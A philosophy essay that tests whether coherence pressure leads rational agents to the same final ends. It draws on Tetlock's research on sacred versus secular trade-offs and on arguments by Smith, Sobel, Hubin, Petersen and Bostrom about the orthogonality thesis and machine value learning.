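# What human conflicts between sacred and secular values show about whether coherence leads rational agents to the same ends

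## The question and the argument to be tested

In the philosophy of practical reason, coherence is the degree to which an agent's ends, beliefs and choices support one another and do not conflict. Some philosophers hold that an agent who keeps removing conflicts among its ends will arrive at particular, reasonable ones, whatever it wanted at the start. That would count against a well-known claim in AI theory that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Psychologists have studied what people do when something they hold sacred, such as a life, conflicts with something ordinary, such as money. Their research suggests that people often become consistent by describing the choice differently or by finding reasons for it afterwards. If agents usually become coherent in this way, the ends they reach may depend on the ends they started with and on how the question was worded.

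In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) gave people a story about Robert, a director at a major hospital. Robert can save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant, but the procedure will cost the hospital $1,000,000. He could instead use the money to buy better equipment and raise salaries enough to attract talented doctors.

The story does not give Robert's opinions, so suppose he believes that nobody should let a child die for the sake of money, that a director should spend the hospital's money wherever it does the most good, and that equipment and doctors would do more good than one transplant. He cannot act on all three beliefs at once, and he has at least three ways to make his attitudes consistent.

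The director can rank the values, for example by putting the rule about children first and using whatever remains in the budget to do the most good. He can give up one of the values and decide that a life has a price. Or he can redescribe the choice. Equipment and doctors save patients too, so he can treat the million dollars as other people's lives and the decision as a choice between one life and several. He then still believes that nobody should let a child die for money, but no longer thinks that he is doing so.

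Any of these would make Robert consistent, but none of them settles what happens to Johnny. If he ranks the values the other way round, the hospital gets the money. If he gives up the duty to do the most good and keeps the rule about children, Johnny gets his liver. Even redescription can work in Johnny's favor, because Robert might conclude that a hospital which lets children die to pay for scanners is not "doing good" in the sense he had in mind. Redescription may also change only his view of which value is at stake, and leave him wanting exactly what he wanted before.

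### Final ends and coherence

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives money as the contrast, since people want it for the things they can buy with it. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, draws the same line for an imaginary machine that maximizes paperclips. The machine may want to mine ore, but only because ore helps it to make paperclips, and it wants those for themselves. (Writers on artificial intelligence usually say "final goal"; the two expressions mean the same.)

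It is harder to tell whether Robert's conflict is between final ends or only between means, because nobody wants an operating table for its own sake. If he wants equipment and doctors because they save patients, and wants to save Johnny because Johnny is a patient, then he may have a single final end and be torn only about how to achieve it. His final ends conflict only if he also cares about something else, such as not abandoning Johnny, however many others the money could save.

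Coherence pressure is whatever moves an agent to change its ends, beliefs or descriptions of a choice so that they conflict less. The term is meant to cover both someone who revises a principle after a week's thought and someone who feels uncomfortable and finds a kinder name for what he is about to do. Petersen gives a very simple case, a machine whose goal both demands and prohibits paperclips under 20 nanometres long. The machine has to change its goal, and it will need a tiebreaker to decide how, because the contradiction favors neither the demand nor the prohibition.

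An agent is structurally rational if its attitudes fit together, whatever their content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates a failure of this with someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. An agent is substantively rational if it responds correctly to reasons. Someone who bets their life savings on a horse race may have perfectly coherent attitudes but is substantively irrational, because there are strong reasons against the bet. On the substantive view, some ends may be irrational in themselves.

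An observer can spot structural irrationality without knowing which attitude is at fault. The encyclopedia's example is Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that he should not hold both. Similarly, someone with no view about who should get the money can see that Robert's three opinions do not fit together.

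Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, points out that a philosopher could easily guarantee that rational agents end up with the same ends by refusing to count anyone as having deliberated properly until they reach the approved conclusions. The interesting claim is that agents would reach those conclusions by a procedure that does not mention them.

### Sacred and secular values

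Tetlock and colleagues define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent importance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary, "secular" goods or exchanging it for them. Sacred values need not be religious. Their examples include the fundamentalist's faith in God, the social democrat's commitment to racial equality and the libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy. The definition concerns what a community professes, and Tetlock and colleagues note that people's choices may contradict what they profess.

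A sacred value differs from a value with a very large weight because comparing it with other things does harm in itself. Someone who puts a dollar figure on a friendship, for example, has already stopped being much of a friend. Comparing apples with oranges is difficult, but people do it at the supermarket without harm.

*Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (Hanselmann and Tanner, 2008) sorts choices by how many sacred values they involve. A routine trade-off involves none, such as choosing between a job that pays better and one that is closer to home. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one, as when the president of a flooded village can pay either for flood protection or for a facelift to the village square. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other. For example, a manager might be able to improve poor working conditions or clean up severe pollution,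 but not both.

As told, Robert's problem is a taboo trade-off. Tetlock and colleagues also wrote a tragic version, in which two dying boys, Johnny and a six-year-old, need the one available liver. When Robert tells himself that the million dollars stands for other patients' lives, he reframes his problem as closer to a tragic one. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it once someone presents it as routine or tragic.

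### Why convergence would count against the orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or ...". He calls this the orthogonality thesis and describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows for some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might have no room for complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how easily anyone could build one with a given goal.

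Bostrom's thesis is compatible with irrational ends. He considers Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on a future Tuesday until the day arrives. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be excellent at prediction and planning either way, and so highly intelligent in the sense the thesis requires. Similarly, he argues that even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an agent might be very good at choosing means but lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts.

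Coherence looks like the basis for a stronger objection to the orthogonality thesis, because it seems closer to what Bostrom already means by intelligence. If high intelligence brings coherence, since an agent with conflicting goals plans badly, and if coherence leads every agent to the same final ends, then a highly intelligent agent could not keep just any goal, and the thesis would be false. Petersen argues roughly this. Michael Smith had earlier argued in *The Moral Problem* that fully rational agents converge, though Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now thinks that the earlier book gave the wrong account of how reason can criticize desires.

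Convergence is the claim that fully rational agents would arrive at the same final ends whatever ends they started with. It differs from what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, which concerns means, such as staying in existence, that would serve almost any final end. Loose wording can also turn convergence into a much weaker claim. Sobel observes that all rational agents might agree about what each of them has reason to do and still want entirely different things. They might also share an end only because it is described in very general terms, such as living a good life. The claim to be tested should therefore be about ends described in some detail. It also has to cover all possible agents, however different they were at the start, because a claim about only the people now alive could be made true by killing everyone who disagreed.

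Refuting convergence would not establish the orthogonality thesis. *General purpose intelligence*, a paper defending the thesis, distinguishes two ways of denying it for the superintelligent machines that humans might design. Convergence is the claim that all of them would have one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the claim that there are some goals none of them could have, which would be enough to contradict the thesis taken strictly. Coherence might well rule out a few ends, starting with self-contradictory ones, and still leave a vast number open. Bostrom's phrase "more or less any" seems to allow for a few such exceptions.

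### The argument

The human evidence suggests an argument against convergence through coherence. It has four premises.

1. When people resolve conflicts between values, coherence pressure is acting on their ends.
2. The outcome depends on where they started, on the order in which they met the relevant considerations, or on how someone described the choice.
3. Skill and reflection do not remove that dependence.
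4. Other rational agents are like people in the relevant respect.

The conclusion is that coherence pressure does not by itself lead to particular ends.

The materials for this argument come from separate literatures, and neither Tetlock nor Petersen nor Sobel combines them in this way. The idea behind premise 1 is close to one Petersen uses on the other side of the debate. He argues that people spend much of their lives figuring out what they really want, and that they can make progress at it, as Scrooge does when he comes to value warm cheer over cold cash. Petersen measures such progress by overall coherence. It is less clear that people in Robert's position are figuring out what they really want. Tetlock and colleagues describe people struggling to protect their private selves and public identities from moral contamination. These people may be under pressure to change their ends, or only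 to look decent while keeping the ends they have.

For premise 2, the evidence about description comes from Tetlock's work on reframing. The worry about starting points comes from philosophers who study reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other until they agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, credit Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath with the point that people may each reach this state and still disagree because they started from different places.

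The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Convergence is a claim about fully rational agents, so a defender can blame haste or poor information for almost anything that hurried or ill-informed people do. Sobel supports something like the premise for tastes. A preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla can be fully informed and under no pressure from the rest of what a person wants, so he expects it to survive ideal deliberation. But tastes are the easy case, as a distinction Sobel borrows from Allan Gibbard shows. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he liked it, whereas he wants himself not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. People who hold a value sacred seem to treat it as Gibbard treats not being cruel, and Sobel's point about tastes doesn't settle what reflection does to such values.

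Bostrom himself warns that human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of possible minds, which could weaken premise 4. How much it does depends on what the argument is for. Convergence covers every possible fully rational agent, so a single kind of fully rational agent whose ends depended on its starting point would be enough to refute it. To predict what a particular artificial agent will do, the agent would have to resemble people much more closely.

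The words "by itself" in the conclusion matter too. Petersen mentions Gibbard's suggestion that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula, bent on maximizing suffering, and he relies on coherence together with certain beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to have. He could therefore accept the conclusion and keep his view. The argument counts against his view only if the dependence in premise 2 persists in agents who hold those beliefs.

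### Start, path and frame dependence

Premise 2 runs together three things that have different consequences.

Start dependence means that agents with different initial ends reach different coherent sets of ends. Imagine two hospital directors, one who cares above all about the patient in the next room and another who cares above all about what the hospital will be able to do in twenty years. Each thinks hard, removes every conflict among his ends, and finishes with roughly the ends he started with. If both were fully rational, convergence would be false, even without evidence about order or wording. But start dependence is compatible with a weaker view, that each agent has one correct answer given its own values. Sobel describes a view of this kind, which he calls Humean. On this view, a debate about what someone has reason to do is a debate about what she would want if she deliberated properly,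 and that question has a correct answer even if other people would want something else.

Path dependence also threatens the weaker view. If deliberation is path dependent, the same initial ends can lead to different coherent sets of ends when the agent meets the same considerations in a different order. Suppose Robert hears Johnny's case on Monday, before he has thought about the budget. He decides that the hospital will never refuse a life-saving operation because of its cost, so he turns down a request for new doctors on Friday. Now suppose the request for doctors comes on Monday. Robert adopts the rule that money goes where it saves the most patients, and when he hears Johnny's case on Friday, the transplant looks like an expensive exception. In both weeks he starts with the same ends and learns the same facts. If both weeks count as proper deliberation, what Robert would want if he deliberated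 properly may depend on the order in which the cases reach him. A Humean can reply that proper deliberation includes going back on Friday to reconsider Monday's rule. Premise 3 concerns whether that would remove the difference.

People who start alike can diverge because they resolve conflicts differently, as well as because they consider cases in a different order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter imagine Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who begin alike and consider the same cases until one case sets a principle against an intuition. Tweedledee ignores the intuition, and Tweedledum changes the principle. They could also have put the case aside for later or become more tolerant of cases that fit the principle badly. According to existing descriptions of the method, both apply it correctly. Baumgaertner and Lassiter ask whether the difference disappears by the end. If it remains, the weaker view faces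 the same difficulty as it does with path dependence, even though the two considered everything in the same order.

Frame dependence is resolving the same choice differently when it is described differently. Robert refuses to weigh a child's life against a million dollars, but agrees to weigh it against the patients whom new doctors would save. Taken alone, frame dependence is the weakest evidence about ends. Robert may have learned from the second description what the money would do, in which case changing his mind is ordinary good reasoning. If he learned nothing new, he may simply have made a mistake, and his ends may be the same under both descriptions. Convergence is harder to defend if Robert has both descriptions in front of him, knows that they fit the same facts, and still has to decide which should govern his choice, because his ends may not settle that.

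## The case that resolving conflicts leads agents to shared ends

Robert's ends may not settle which description of his choice he should use, but he can still argue about it. A colleague might convince him that no hospital should put a price on a patient, and he would then probably want something different. People change their minds about what is worth wanting, and their desires tend to follow. Smith based his 1994 case for convergence, in *The Moral Problem*, on this familiar fact.

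### Smith's argument in *The Moral Problem*

*Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) sets out three claims that each look true but together look inconsistent: moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts; anyone who makes a moral judgment will have some desire to act on it, unless she is irrational in some way; and beliefs alone cannot motivate. Smith's solution was to treat a moral belief as a belief about what the person would want if she were fully rational. Such a belief can be true or false, and a rational person who held it would also have the desire. But the facts would be objective only if all fully rational people wanted the same things, so Smith had to argue that they would.

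He began with how someone can criticize an intrinsic desire, which is his term for a desire for something as a final end. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, he required a fully rational agent to have no false beliefs, to have all the relevant true ones, and to deliberate correctly, which includes working out means and vividly imagining the options. He added that the agent's intrinsic desires should be suitably general and belong to a maximally coherent and unified set. Hubin's *Converging on values* (1999) gives an example that suits the theory well. Two people want their friends to flourish but have no such desire for strangers. When they try to make their desires systematic, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, and both come to want everyone to flourish.

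Smith realized that these requirements do not force agreement, since people want very different things without seeming to fall short in generality, coherence or unity. He therefore tied desires to beliefs about what is desirable. Suppose two people both believe that they would want to do something if they had a maximally informed, coherent and unified set of desires, but only one of them wants to do it. Smith argued that this person has the more coherent mind, even if the shared belief is false. If he is right, a person whose beliefs about what is desirable change may have to change her final ends too in order to stay as coherent.

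Smith's last step was that arguments do change such beliefs. He expected people who seek reflective equilibrium in ethics to gradually lose confidence in claims that the arguments did not support. As the arguments improved, people's beliefs about what is desirable would converge, and so would their desires. At the limit, all ideal reasoners would find the same things desirable and want them. He thought the decline of religious thinking and better critical thinking were already putting more people in a position to make this kind of progress.

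The argument does not define full rationality by the conclusions a rational person reaches, so it avoids the trick that Sobel warned about. It also does not seem to require that people share any desires at the start. An argument could convince someone who has never cared about strangers that their good is desirable, and coherence would then lead her to want it.

Smith needed convergence to hold for every possible being whose desires survive criticism. To explain why, he imagines that every actual person wants only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree perfectly, but only by accident. In some other possible world everyone would want only something else, and the moral facts there would be different. Morality would then depend on which desires people happened to have, which is the relativism he was trying to avoid. Hubin quotes the book's statement of the stronger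 claim: "Reason itself determines the content of our fully rational desires".

### Tastes, ideals and the record of moral argument

Smith accounts for differences in taste without giving up convergence. He prefers beer to wine, and he counts that preference as part of his circumstances. Someone with the opposite preference can agree with him that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a bar that sells good wine, and that anyone who prefers beer has a reason to go elsewhere. So they can order different drinks and still agree about what there is reason to do. Sobel considers this a real gain for the convergence view, because it lets that view handle tastes about as well as the Humean view does.

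The answer covers tastes but not what Gibbard calls ideals, such as his opposition to cruelty. So rational agents would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then agree on the ideals. Sobel points out that this agreement would have to extend well beyond morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they were to stop caring about fashion, but they don't think others are immoral or irrational for dressing badly. Gibbard calls such ideals existential, because the person who holds them regards them as a choice that reason leaves open. Full convergence would require people to give up these ideals through deliberation, or at least to discover that reason had dictated them all along. People seem to hold sacred values as ideals too, so those values raise the same difficulty.

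Counting desires as circumstances preserves agreement among rational agents, but it also weakens that agreement. Smith held that a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would advise her to do, given her actual faults. Strandberg retells Smith's example of a man who has just suffered a humiliating defeat at squash and wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racket. His rational self would calmly walk over and shake hands, but would advise him to leave the court. Strandberg objects that ideal advisers might agree completely and still give different advice to two people in the same situation whose desires differ. What each person ought to do would again depend partly on her desires.

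A defender of convergence also needs to specify how detailed the shared desires must be. Sobel warns that otherwise the defender can answer each new disagreement with a vaguer description that both sides accept, such as "wanting to listen to music" instead of "wanting to play *Exile on Main Street* very loud."

Smith also argued that without convergence nobody would have any reasons, since a reason based on a desire someone merely happened to have would be arbitrary. Sobel replies that he would still have a reason to avoid pain, or to choose the ice cream he likes, whatever rational beings elsewhere turned out to want. Even if Smith were right that reasons require convergence, that would not be evidence that rational agents do converge.

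His evidence was historical. He said that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped end disputes that once looked hopeless, which suggests that people have been converging on moral truths that were far from obvious. Sobel doubts that good reasoning produced this agreement. Much of the argument contained factual and logical mistakes, and much of it relied on religious authority. Much was also directed at people who were in no position to object, or who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. To support convergence among all rational agents, the historical record would have to include people from radically different cultures who came to agree because the arguments were sound. Sobel does not show that there are no such cases, and his objection leaves open whether people would agree if they argued well.

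### Hubin's pessimism

Hubin concedes more to the convergence view than many Humeans would, because he thinks correcting someone's beliefs can change even what they want for its own sake. A man who loves dangerous sports may learn that they frighten his family, and may try to lose the desire because he cares more about not frightening them. Someone who wants his own happiness for its own sake may discover that this desire makes other people distrust him, and may try to want happiness less in order to be happier. In both examples, though, the new belief influences him because of another desire he already has.

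One person might want others to flourish for its own sake, while another wants, for its own sake, that they suffer and die. Hubin sees no reason to expect their desires to converge, even if both had all the relevant facts and unlimited time to make their desires systematic. Human beings might still agree, perhaps because no one is like the second person, or because anyone who is also has other desires that would eventually change her. But then human nature would explain the agreement, and Smith needed reason to explain it. Hubin adds that people may be inclined to agree with those around them. That could make their values more alike without showing that they had found the right ones.

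This is start dependence, and Smith has a reply to it. Hubin's two people organize the desires they began with, whereas Smith's reasoners also argue about what is desirable. The malevolent person could lose that argument, and she would then have to change her desires or live with a conflict between what she wants and what she believes desirable. But on Smith's theory, something is desirable if all fully rational agents would want it, so the two of them are arguing about where ideal deliberation ends. The fact that it ends in a particular place cannot explain why it ends there. As Hubin notes, giving the deliberators true beliefs about value at the outset would be blatantly circular.

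The link between beliefs and desires may also be weaker than the reply needs. Strandberg finds no clear account of how a desire can cohere with a belief. He also points out that rationality would require you both to want what you would want if your desires were completely coherent and to want what you believe you would then want, and these requirements can conflict. Someone who is wrong about what she would want can meet the second requirement by acquiring a desire that takes her further from meeting the first. So false beliefs can shape desires as readily as true ones, and the link brings people's desires closer together only if their beliefs about what is desirable are already improving.

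Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* discusses a hard case of this sort, the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's answer to Harman is inadequate, and stresses how much Smith's theory demands. Every fully rational agent must agree, so a single holdout would defeat the theory.

Hubin describes two other possibilities. First, deliberation might drive apart people who begin with similar desires. You and I may disagree slightly about how steeply income tax should rise, but after learning the facts and working out what we really care about, I may want a radically egalitarian society while you want a laissez-faire one. Second, deliberation might lead from the same desires to more than one result. Hubin calls a set of desires an "admissible successor" to an agent's existing set if the agent could reach it without rational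 error, by losing false beliefs, gaining relevant true ones and deliberating correctly. His underdetermination thesis holds that at least one set of desires has at least two admissible successors.

A version of his fruit example shows how this could happen. Suppose someone wants strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but does not want blackberries or tangerines. She could change her mind about oranges and blackberries, and end up wanting all the berries and no citrus fruit, or about blackberries and tangerines, and end up wanting everything. Either change would make her desires more orderly, and either would revise two of her five original attitudes. Hubin himself uses the example to ask what mistake she was making before she changed her mind, which is also hard to answer on the convergence view.

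A scientist with two theories that fit the data equally well can look for more data, but Smith's account offers no equivalent, because it holds that a desire is correct only by being the outcome of correct deliberation. Hubin calls the underdetermination thesis almost certainly true but offers no proof. A stricter measure of unity might break some of the ties. If the thesis is true, it also counts against the weaker Humean view, because what someone's ideal self would want might depend on an arbitrary feature of her psychology.

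### Smith's reassessment

Thirty years later Smith judged that his argument for convergence had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each does his best to reach reflective equilibrium, examines the other's premises, and finds grounds for rejecting them that satisfy him. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, and each has desires that match his theory.

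If ideal reasoners converge, then when two reasoners reach different ends, at least one must have gone wrong, but it is hard to say which, or how. The conclusions of a reflective equilibrium argument are only as credible as its premises. Smith describes this problem as garbage in, garbage out, and credits it to Kelly and McGrath's 2010 paper "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" To pick out the ideal reasoner, he would need to say which premises are credible. He cannot say they are the ones that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because what is desirable is supposed to be whatever ideal reasoners converge on.

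In 1994 he tried to answer this by saying that reasoners with bad premises are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not define either without first assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share. He calls the attempt a failure and says this makes matters worse for the view he wanted to defend, because if morality requires every ideal reasoner to converge, and nobody can explain why they would, then perhaps nothing is morally desirable.

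The story of Shinger and Shcanlon does not refute convergence. Smith stipulates that both are excellent philosophers and that each is satisfied with his own views, but a defender of convergence can still insist that one of them has overlooked something. However, because each man's views are coherent as far as anyone can tell, the defender needs something other than coherence to show which of them is mistaken.

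### The argument from agency

Smith looks for that something in the nature of agency. He borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea of a goodness-fixing kind, a kind with its own standard for ranking its members. For example, a good parasite is one that succeeds in feeding off its host, and calling it good does not imply moral approval. Agents have desires and form beliefs about how to satisfy them. The ideal agent, then, fully has and exercises the capacities needed to do what she has most reason to do. She does so robustly, meaning she would still do it if her circumstances were somewhat different.

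Smith compares two accounts of such an agent. On the Humean account, her intrinsic desires need only be general, coherent and unified, and she needs enough self-control to act on her own judgment. Smith thinks this leaves her vulnerable, because her desires next year may lead her to undo what she is doing now, and other people may get in her way. She would be safer if she wanted to keep her capacities to learn about the world and get what she wants, and wanted not to interfere with her later use of them. But the Humean cannot criticize her for lacking these desires, since her other desires may be fully coherent without them.

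On the second account, lacking these desires is a fault, and the desires concern all agents. An ideal agent wants everyone to have the capacities to learn and to satisfy their desires, and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities unless that use interferes with others. The agents around her are also ideal, so they don't interfere with her. Smith prefers this account because it makes the ideal agent's success depend less on luck, without assuming any more about the natural world than the Humean account does.

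If Smith is right, all possible ideal agents share two final ends, roughly to help and not to interfere, and otherwise live as they please. He calls this a more limited convergence than the one he argued for in 1994. He also withdraws his old claim that an arbitrary desire cannot give anyone a reason, so the desire for ice cream in Sobel's example can give someone a reason. The two shared ends are vague, and so are their weights when they conflict. Smith would settle some of the details by agreed social rules and others by reflective equilibrium, which should now begin from these two ends instead of the moral opinions people feel surest of. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) presents the result as two moral principles that people have to weigh against each other, one close to a deontological principle and the other to a consequentialist one.

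The new argument still requires coherence, but coherence no longer produces the shared ends. Smith's own complaint against the Humean is that an agent could have a maximally coherent and unified set of desires without any desire to help others or leave them alone. In 1994 he was predicting where deliberation would lead people, whereas now he is describing a standard for agents. An agent can fall short of that standard while being coherent, well informed and very good at getting what it wants. Such an agent would be defective in Smith's sense, but it could exist, which is all Bostrom's argument requires.

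Part of the extra robustness comes from giving the ideal agent ideal neighbors, so a Humean may question the standard and ask why those neighbors' desires should count toward how good an agent she is. Smith considers an agent who is safe because she can dominate everyone else, and replies that her success is still fragile because she would be less powerful in slightly different circumstances. How much this fragility matters presumably depends on how secure her power is.

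### How a machine could learn its final ends

Petersen's argument for shared ends starts from the practical problem that nobody can write down a complex goal in full. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, C-clamps, paperclips too flimsy to use, or paperclips in a computer simulation. It also leaves open whether to count objects that will never clip paper because the machine has turned all the people and paper into paperclips. Programmers could settle some of these questions beforehand, but not all. Giving the machine a sample and asking for more like it doesn't help much, because things can resemble the sample in countless ways. So a machine with a complex goal will have to learn what that goal is.

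A machine can easily learn an instrumental goal such as mining ore, because it can test whether mining ore serves a further goal. A final end serves no further goal, so the machine can't test it this way. If the machine changes its final end for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final end all along. If it changes the end for no reason, the change is arbitrary and wouldn't count as learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, because it motivates David Hume's view that beliefs can't change what someone wants unless that person already has some other goal.

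Petersen responds to the dilemma with specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists in filling in ends that are too abstract to act on. Aristotle remarked that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude until someone says what happiness is. Scrooge's change of heart might therefore be a new final end or only a better means to the happiness he always wanted, and Petersen concludes that no sharp line separates the two. Overall coherence among the agent's beliefs, possible goals and ways of achieving them guides how it fills in its ends. He thinks this standard has enough substance to influence reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself, which would avoid the dilemma.

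Petersen finds a rough model in a design that Bostrom discusses. The machine considers many utility functions, each of which scores every possible state of the world, and estimates how likely each is to be the right one. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) gives the example of a machine that is 3 percent confident in one function, 17 percent confident in another, and so on. To value a world, the machine multiplies each function's score for that world by the probability that the function is correct, given that world, and adds up the results. As it learns more, the probabilities change, and so does what it pursues.

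Whether this escapes the dilemma depends on what makes a utility function the right one. Bostrom's design relies on a fixed "value criterion", such as "maximize the realization of the values described in this envelope". The machine may revise its guesses about what the envelope contains, but the criterion stays the same, and Bostrom says that learning changes only the machine's beliefs about its goal. Petersen is willing to count this as learning a final end if the goal starts out mysterious enough, and people may well learn theirs in the same way. But then two machines with different envelopes can both reason perfectly and arrive at different final ends. Specificationism explains how an agent might reason about its final ends, but it does not show that all agents would reach the same ones.

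### From one agent's goals to everyone's

Petersen argues for shared ends by widening the set of goals that have to cohere, starting with those of the agent's future self. An agent has poor plans if it expects its later self to undo them, as a man with Future Tuesday Indifference would have to expect. Bostrom accepts something similar, since an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them. But software can copy and rewrite itself so freely that there may be no fact about which later program is the same agent. Bostrom suggests that we might then tell agents apart by their values and speak of "teleological threads". Petersen calls a future self or descendant on the same thread a successor, and a past self or ancestor a predecessor.

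Petersen then applies the argument to the machine's predecessors. The machine directs its successors toward its goals, and it can see that its predecessors, including its human designers, directed it toward theirs. So it will look for a version of its goal that recognizably belongs to the same thread as their goals, and it will settle on paperclips that people can use. If the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on her first boss at an office supply store, the machine will notice that she too has predecessors, and that no sharp line divides her goals from other people's. While it is still working out its own final end, it cannot tell where one thread stops and another begins, and just has many conflicting goals to reconcile. Petersen says that forming one's own goals by making everyone's cohere "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

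If the step from a machine's own goals to everyone's is sound, it supports convergence more strongly than anything in Smith's original argument. Machines with very different designers would all be trying to harmonize the same collection of goals, so their starting points would hardly matter. Petersen offers the argument as devil's advocate, and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 percent. He grants that the argument combines several plausible claims, which are less plausible together than separately. He also grants that it would not apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to program exactly, such as maximizing the number of objects of a certain alloy, shape and size.

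The step seems to fail where he turns from successors to predecessors. An agent has a reason to control its successors because it wants its present goals achieved. That reason starts from the goals it has, and gives it no reason to take on the goals of whoever made it. A machine that wants paperclips of any kind will want its copies to want them too, and can regard its designers' preference for usable ones as a fact about its own history. Petersen himself later says something comparable about people. Evolution shaped our desires in ways that led to reproduction, but he does not conclude that reproduction is our one true final goal. (The comparison is imperfect, because evolution had no intentions for us to respect.)

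Appealing to threads doesn't resolve the difficulty. If two agents must share values to be on the same thread, then a designer whose values differ from the machine's is not on its thread. If a causal connection is enough, she is on the thread, but the argument about keeping one's goals over time no longer gives the machine a reason to respect her goals.

Petersen could answer that the machine has no definite goal yet, and that its designers' intentions are the best guide to what "paperclip" was supposed to mean. Those intentions are the best guide if the machine is trying to do what its designers meant. But then the designers gave it that aim, much as if they had handed it the envelope, and coherence only helps it work out the details.

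The lack of sharp lines between persons does not support the case for shared ends either. Petersen draws on Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, who tried to derive concern for others from people's concern for their own futures. The usual objection is that I will benefit from a sacrifice for my future self but not from one for a stranger, and Parfit tried to undermine the distinction between self and others on which this depends. His argument challenges an egoist, who gives himself special treatment and may have to justify it. But the paperclip maximizer does not care who ends up with the paperclips, or whether it survives to see them, so it can accept everything Parfit says about persons and still pursue only paperclips.

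The machine will have to take account of other agents' goals as facts. A chess player considers what her opponent wants in order to beat him, and her belief that he wants to win coheres with her wish that he lose. To make everyone's goals inputs to its own, the machine would need a further end, such as a desire that others get what they want. Smith faced the same problem when he extended an agent's concern from her own future to everyone else, and he addressed it by making the desires to help and not to interfere part of the ideal.

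Even with everyone's goals on the table, someone has to decide how much each of them counts. Petersen illustrates the problem with Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored and weighed ten objectives. Petersen imagines just three, with these scores:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
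| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Columbia wins 20 to 19 if the scores are simply added. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins 67 to 61, and with weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins 69 to 61. Either set of weights gives the Raiffas a consistent ranking, so they can't decide where to live by consistency alone. Petersen accepts that arbitrary influences, such as mood and the framing of the question, typically affect choices like this. But he argues that such choices aren't entirely arbitrary, since people wouldn't fret over them unless they thought one combination really was better. People may fret for that reason, but they could be wrong that one combination is better.

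By 2020 Petersen called the comfort he had found in his earlier argument "pretty cold". He still suspected that nothing could be an intelligent agent without seeking coherence. But he wrote that no agent could seek "pure" coherence for its own sake, because it needs other goals to make coherent, such as seeking food or images of paperclips. He therefore proposed giving a machine many simple values that would combine into a complex and friendly one. He admitted that finding the right combination would be hard, since there might be no chance to try again after a failure.

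## The case that coherence leaves ends open

Petersen came to think that an agent can only seek coherence among goals it already has. If so, an agent that starts with terrible goals might just end up with a more coherent version of them. Gibbard raised this possibility in 1999 with the example of Caligula, the Roman emperor remembered for his cruelty.

### A coherent Caligula

Gibbard was answering the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who defends an idea that goes back to Kant. As Petersen summarizes it, simply being an agent who seeks a consistent policy for acting makes one ethical. If that is true, and if intelligence requires being a coherent agent, every superintelligent machine would be ethical. Gibbard replied that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering.

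It is hard to find the conflict in such a person. Imagine a reformer who wants as little suffering as possible and ranks all outcomes accordingly. Caligula can take her ranking and turn it upside down. If she prefers a mild winter to a famine, and a famine to a plague, she also prefers a mild winter to a plague, and his preferences run just as smoothly in the other direction. They would go round in a circle only if hers did. The two agree about the facts, including what hurts people, and he may be as patient and well organized as she is. (The historical Caligula presumably was not.)

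A Kantian might object that Caligula has no good reason to mind his own pain while causing other people's. That would be a fair objection to an ordinary sadist, but a Caligula who values all suffering equally welcomes his own too. He avoids it only when he needs to stay well enough to cause more suffering.

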